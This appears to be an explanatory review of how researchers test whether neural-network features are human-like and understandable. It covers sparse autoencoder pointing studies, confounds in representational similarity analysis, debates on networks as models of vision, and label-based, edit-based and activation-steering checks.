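A substitute for human judges can be useful without being right about every feature. If its errors are random, they mostly cancel out in an average. For example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature shrink to about 0.003 in an average over 1,000 features, which is small enough for a difference of 0.02 between two methods to be detectable. This is a good argument for automatic scores, and it helps explain why LPIPS was poor on single features but tracked the averages as well as DreamSim did.

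Computed similarity can replace human judges in comparing methods only if its average error is the same for every method. If a formula overrates rarely active features by 0.05, any method that produces such features scores 0.05 too high on them, and testing more features doesn't correct this. A formula that ranks ordinary networks correctly may therefore still be biased when one of the methods is a sparse autoencoder, whose features are rarely active.

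Researchers can estimate this kind of bias with a modest number of human ratings. Suppose a substitute gives method A an average of 0.85 and method B an average of 0.80. People rate 100 randomly chosen features from each method, and their scores average 0.06 below the substitute's for A and 0.01 below for B. Subtracting these differences gives 0.79 for both methods, so A's apparent advantage came from the substitute's bias. At $16 per feature, the check would cost about $3,200.

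## Does agreement with people show that a model's concepts are human-like or understandable?

An alignment score, which measures how well a network matches people's similarity judgments, can be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to whether people will find the network's features easy to understand or whether it has the same concepts as people. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a measure captures what researchers take it to measure.

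### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues tested six image networks to see whether those more aligned with people also have more understandable features. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they were trained to reproduce labels that people had given to photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which learn without such labels and serve as the base for many other programs. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

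The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most for classifying it, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks, leaving about 13,400 responses.

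To score a click, the researchers took the heatmap's value at that point and found its percentile p within the picture. They also found the percentile p_μ of the picture's average value. For clicks above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

If the average is at the 70th percentile and the click lands at the 91st, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on an average spot scores 0.5 whether the feature's activity is concentrated or spread out.

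The descriptions got two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the cosine similarity, computed with a version of CLIP, between a description and the most active patches of the nine photographs. Mismatched pairs average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table shows the results, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
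|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were, so asking people whether they understand a feature can't replace testing whether they do.

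The pointing gap is less certain for some networks than for others. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from more than six points to less than two (73.8 against 72.4 and 72.2). DINOv2 (64.9) and SigLIP (57.8) still scored well below ViT-B. Choosing features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs may also have favoured networks trained with labels.

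### Which kind of alignment goes with clear features?

Colin and colleagues then correlated these scores with other properties of the six networks. Coarse alignment concerns things from different categories, and fine alignment concerns things within one category.

| Property of the network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of activation | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse alignment, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
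| Coarse alignment, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine alignment, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine alignment, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at dividing scenes into objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Locality was the best predictor. It measures how far a feature's activity concentrates on a small part of the picture:

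H = (√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of points in the heatmap. With four points, H is 1 if all the activity is at one point, 0.59 if two points share it equally, and 0 if all four do. It makes sense that people find a feature easier to understand when the heatmap highlights a beak than when it covers half the scene. Locality also predicted how well people described the features, which suggests that the result isn't just due to the pointing task favoring small targets.

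Coarse alignment with THINGS was the next best predictor, and fine alignment predicted nothing. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report the same pattern and also found that fine alignment was uniformly high. If the networks hardly differ in fine alignment, it can't explain much of the difference in how understandable they are.

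This is suggestive, but with only six networks the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the coarse correlation is about 0.09 to 0.98 on THINGS (r = 0.84) and −0.24 to 0.97 on Levels (r = 0.71). Only the THINGS result was significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the two results don't contradict each other. The data also don't rule out a benefit from fine alignment, since the interval for the correlation of −0.41 extends up to 0.60. The negative correlations with accuracy are likewise too imprecise to show that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

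The paper calls these figures rank correlations, but 0.84 is probably an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, because the highest rank correlations possible with six networks and no ties are 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83. The distinction matters because a rank correlation of 0.83 wouldn't be significant in an exact test (p = 0.058).

The paper also reports 33 such correlations, counting those in its appendix. At a 5% threshold, one or two would be significant by chance even if none of the measures were related. Dividing the threshold by 33 to correct for this leaves only one significant result, the correlation between locality and plausibility.

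Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse alignment may rise and fall together, in which case comparing six networks can't show which one matters. AligNet training already makes networks match people's coarse judgments more closely, so researchers could test the effect of alignment by running the pointing task on the same network before and after that training. If people locate its features better afterward, alignment probably helps. Until someone runs that test, a high score on THINGS is a modest reason to expect clearer features on average, and very weak evidence about any particular feature.

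### One similarity table, different properties

An invented example shows a more basic problem with inferring matching concepts from matching similarities. System A registers only an object's shape, and system B registers only its colour. Each system gives two objects a similarity of 1 if they match on the property it registers and 0 if they don't.

| Pair | System A (shape) | System B (colour) |
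|---|---|---|
| Tomato, cherry | 1 | 1 |
| Banana, corn cob | 1 | 1 |
| The other four pairs | 0 | 0 |

The two tables are identical because the round things here are red and the long things are yellow. If people rate the pairs the same way, both systems match people perfectly. Neither more ratings nor a better estimate of the noise ceiling would help tell the two systems apart.

Now replace the cherry with a chilli, which is long and red, and the corn cob with a grapefruit, which is round and yellow.

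| Pair | System A (shape) | System B (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato, grapefruit | 1 | 0 |
| Chilli, banana | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato, chilli | 0 | 1 |
| Grapefruit, banana | 0 | 1 |
| Tomato, banana | 0 | 0 |
| Chilli, grapefruit | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the tables falls from 1 to −0.5, although neither system has changed. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls the false match a mimic effect and its dependence on the chosen items a modulation effect. The paper's own example compares a system that registers shininess with one that registers shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are alike in both ways, and a dog differs from a light bulb in both.

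They also produced the mimic effect in real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from ten categories, and other copies on the same photographs with a single pixel added at a position that depended on the category. The copies trained with the added pixel learned to rely on it alone, so they classified perfectly when it was there and no better than chance when it wasn't.

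In one version, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that categories the ordinary network treated as similar had pixels close together. The copy trained on those pixels had a similarity table that matched the ordinary network's almost as well as a second ordinary network's did. The match was much worse with other arrangements, and it was poor for every copy when the test photographs had no added pixel.

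Dujmović and colleagues also did this with brain data, placing small patches on pictures according to how similarly neurons in a macaque's visual cortex responded to the categories. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the macaque's similarity table as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

One objection is that pixels would not be arranged like this unless someone did it deliberately. The paper's last experiment tries to answer this by using only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, it placed pixels for faces and bodies near each other and far from those for inanimate things. A network trained on these pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real categories often have this structure. Cats and dogs are similar in shape, colour and texture, and airplanes differ from both in all three, so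 almost any property could produce roughly the right table of similarities.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences of this kind are probable, not just possible. That goes a little further than their evidence, since they haven't identified a property that produced a false match in any published result. They admit that finding one would be hard. But they have shown that a good match over a varied set of natural pictures is weak evidence about which properties a network uses. The same reasoning applies when the table comes from people's ratings instead of neurons.

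Some philosophers, called holists, think a concept is nothing more than its relations to other concepts, so on their view two systems with the same similarities have the same concepts by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the similarities depend on which items the researcher tests. A holist who saw only the first set of foods would have to say that systems A and B share their concepts, then retract that after seeing the second set. A holist could insist on comparing every possible item, which would reveal the difference between the two systems, but no real evaluation comes close to that.

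### The same answers from opposite tables

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a network must answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. One network could have one unit that is active when at least one switch is on and another that is active when both are, and subtract the second from the first. Another network could have one unit for "only the left switch" and one for "only the right switch", and add them. Both networks always give the right answer. The table shows the squared distances between each network's internal states.

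| Pair of inputs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Both off, both on | 2 | 0 |
| Left only, right only | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

These distances have a correlation of −1. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) gives a similar example of two networks that compute this function and have negatively correlated tables.

Trained networks show a milder version of this. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed a complicated function looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple functions. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in a network's inputs can allow many internal arrangements that work equally well but have different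 similarity tables. Further training can move a network from one arrangement to another, so its alignment with people could change while its answers stayed the same.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple linear networks mathematically and finds that similarity tables reliably reflect what networks compute only when constraints on the networks leave one possible table for each function. Even then, two different constraints can produce different tables for the same function. A mismatch with people's similarity judgments therefore does not prove that a network lacks the concept people are using.

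### Prediction or controlled experiment?

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue more broadly against reading too much into a good match. Many researchers had called neural networks the best models of human vision because they predicted people's errors and brain activity better than any other model. Bowers and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though it has no gears.

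In a prediction-based study, researchers show a network many varied pictures and give it one overall score for how well it predicts people's responses. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the pictures and measure how the responses change. For example, if a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, people usually say "cat", whereas many networks go by the texture. An overall score wouldn't show which property a network relied on, or what to fix if the score were low.

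Overall scores can also be unstable. Brain-Score is a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data. It had two tests for the primary visual cortex, and networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top 10 on the first test and below 110th on the second. Even untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain data fairly well.

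Agreement with people is weak evidence of human likeness if the network could not have failed the test. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) restates the objection: a good result hardly supports the claim of human likeness if nobody has done anything that would have exposed the claim as false.

The journal published many replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims were exaggerated, but they blame the people who made those claims. They point out that some newer networks rely on shape much as people do, so a list of failures describes only the networks of the time. For many of the psychological findings, no other model that can process photographs succeeds either. They also think an explanation has to make good predictions before anyone should trust it.

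In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complain that the critics offer no alternative and would split the field into separate models for separate findings. They prefer to add new comparisons to a shared set of tests. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accept more of the criticism and argue that as networks grow, their strategies become less like those of humans.

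Several commentators thought Bowers and colleagues wanted to abandon neural networks. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues say they never proposed this, and that modifying such networks is one of four approaches they recommend. They do reject the demand that every serious model of vision be able to process photographs.

Bowers and colleagues are right about what a good match can show, whether or not networks are the best models of vision. Their opponents can accept this and still defend shared tests, because a shared test can include controlled comparisons. An evaluation based on similarity judgments could include them by using triplets for which two properties give different answers, like the tomato, the chilli and the grapefruit. Human answers would still be the standard, but the result would show which property the network shares with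 people. Wichmann and colleagues would add that it shows this only for the network tested.

### Concepts that people lack

Scoring a network against people also assumes that people already have the right concepts. A feature could respond to a real pattern that nobody has noticed. Judges would then fail to find the intruder, and the feature would get the same low score as a meaningless one.

Colin and colleagues suggest that one reason foundation models did worse in their study is that these models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. This is speculation, and their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the features were spread over too much of the picture.

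Chess provides better evidence. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied a program that learned chess by playing itself. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from weaker ones. They kept a direction only if a less trained version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and if it captured something more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

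Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new positions. All four did better after studying. With so few players, we can't easily tell how much of the gain came from practice. But AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, so it would have been a mistake to treat the players' first answers as ground truth and judge its concepts wrong where they differed.

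Teaching people to recognize a feature can help distinguish an unfamiliar concept from no concept at all. If judges find a feature's intruders 25% of the time at first and 70% of the time after studying labelled examples, the feature has a pattern that people can learn. If they stay near chance, the feature may be meaningless, or the teaching may have been poor. The final test needs new examples, because judges could otherwise succeed by remembering the ones they studied.

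Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for such concepts. Existing words lead people to the nearest human concept, which may be the wrong one. To show how a new word could work, they added one to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding. One such word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already had both concepts, so the demonstrations show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Conveying a model's concept to people is harder, and the chess study comes closer to doing that.

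### Labels and edited pictures

Researchers can check features against labels instead of asking which items look alike. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labeled with attributes such as "striped belly", and street and household scenes labeled with the objects in them.

They count a feature as either on or off and measure its match with a label by the F₁ score:

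F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Autoencoders often split one concept between several features, so Klotz and colleagues build up small groups of features and count a label as present whenever any feature in the group is on. Suppose 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies. A feature that is on for ten of these birds and no others has an F₁ of 20/30, or 0.67. A second feature is on for eight of the other ten striped birds and for two birds with plain bellies. Together, the two features give 18 hits, two false alarms and two misses, which raises F₁ to 0.90.

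Their method doesn't quite fit their example, in which one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies. The method counts a label as present when either feature is on, so it would label striped wings and plain bellies as striped bellies. It can recover a concept that an autoencoder has split into separate cases, but not one that requires two features at once.

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, as happened with the pixel networks. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, without changing anything else. In the scenes, the generator removed one kind of object. They checked the edited images with a classifier and by eye.

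For the birds, the score is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are on, minus the same change for the removed attribute. If the features for "spotted" are on in 20% of pictures before the edit and 70% after, and those for "solid" go from 80% to 40%, the score is 0.50 − (−0.40) = 0.90. The highest possible score is 2.

Both measures passed a basic check, since they dropped sharply when the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones or with random numbers. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, which measures how similar a feature's images are, barely changed. (Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole autoencoders and concede that it wasn't designed for this.)

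The match with the labels and the response to edited pictures don't always agree. For one type of autoencoder trained on the birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A bigger set of features gives more chances of finding one that happens to match a label. Across autoencoders trained on the scenes, the two measures were almost unrelated or negatively related. Evaluators who use labels should therefore test edited pictures too.

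### Changing the model's own activity

An edited picture shows what a feature responds to, but the model might not use that feature. To find out, researchers can change the feature itself while the model is running and see what happens to the output. With a sparse autoencoder, adding c to a feature's coefficient adds c times the feature's direction to the model's activity.

Suppose a feature is labeled "French text". If a researcher sets its coefficient to zero partway through a French sentence and the model switches to English, the feature probably helps the model write French. If the model continues in French, either it doesn't use the feature or other features can do the same job. A very large change to the coefficient is harder to interpret, because it can put the model into a state that no real text would produce.

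This kind of test could distinguish two networks with the same similarity table. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* warns that the standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share internal circuits from networks whose combined output merely looks the same. In the invented example, switching off the features for colour would ruin system B's similarities and leave system A's unchanged.

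Each of these checks relies on people in a different place:

| Check | What it assumes | Where human judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Matching features to labels | The list of labels includes the feature's concept | People choose the labels and apply them to the pictures |
| Editing one attribute of a picture | The edit changes nothing else that affects the feature | People choose the attribute and approve the edits |
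| Changing the model's activity | The model could reach the altered state by itself | People decide which effect would confirm the feature's label |
| Teaching the concept to people | The examples can't be solved with an easier rule | People's success on new examples is the score |

Researchers can't use labels or edited pictures to recognise a concept that nobody has listed. Klotz and colleagues also point out that poor labels undermine the test with edited pictures, because the labels determine which features it examines.

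Tests that change a model's activity depend least on what people find similar. For example, a researcher could switch off a feature in a chess program and show that it matters by measuring how much worse the program plays, without knowing what the feature means. To say what it stands for, someone would still have to look at the positions where the program went wrong and work out what they have in common.
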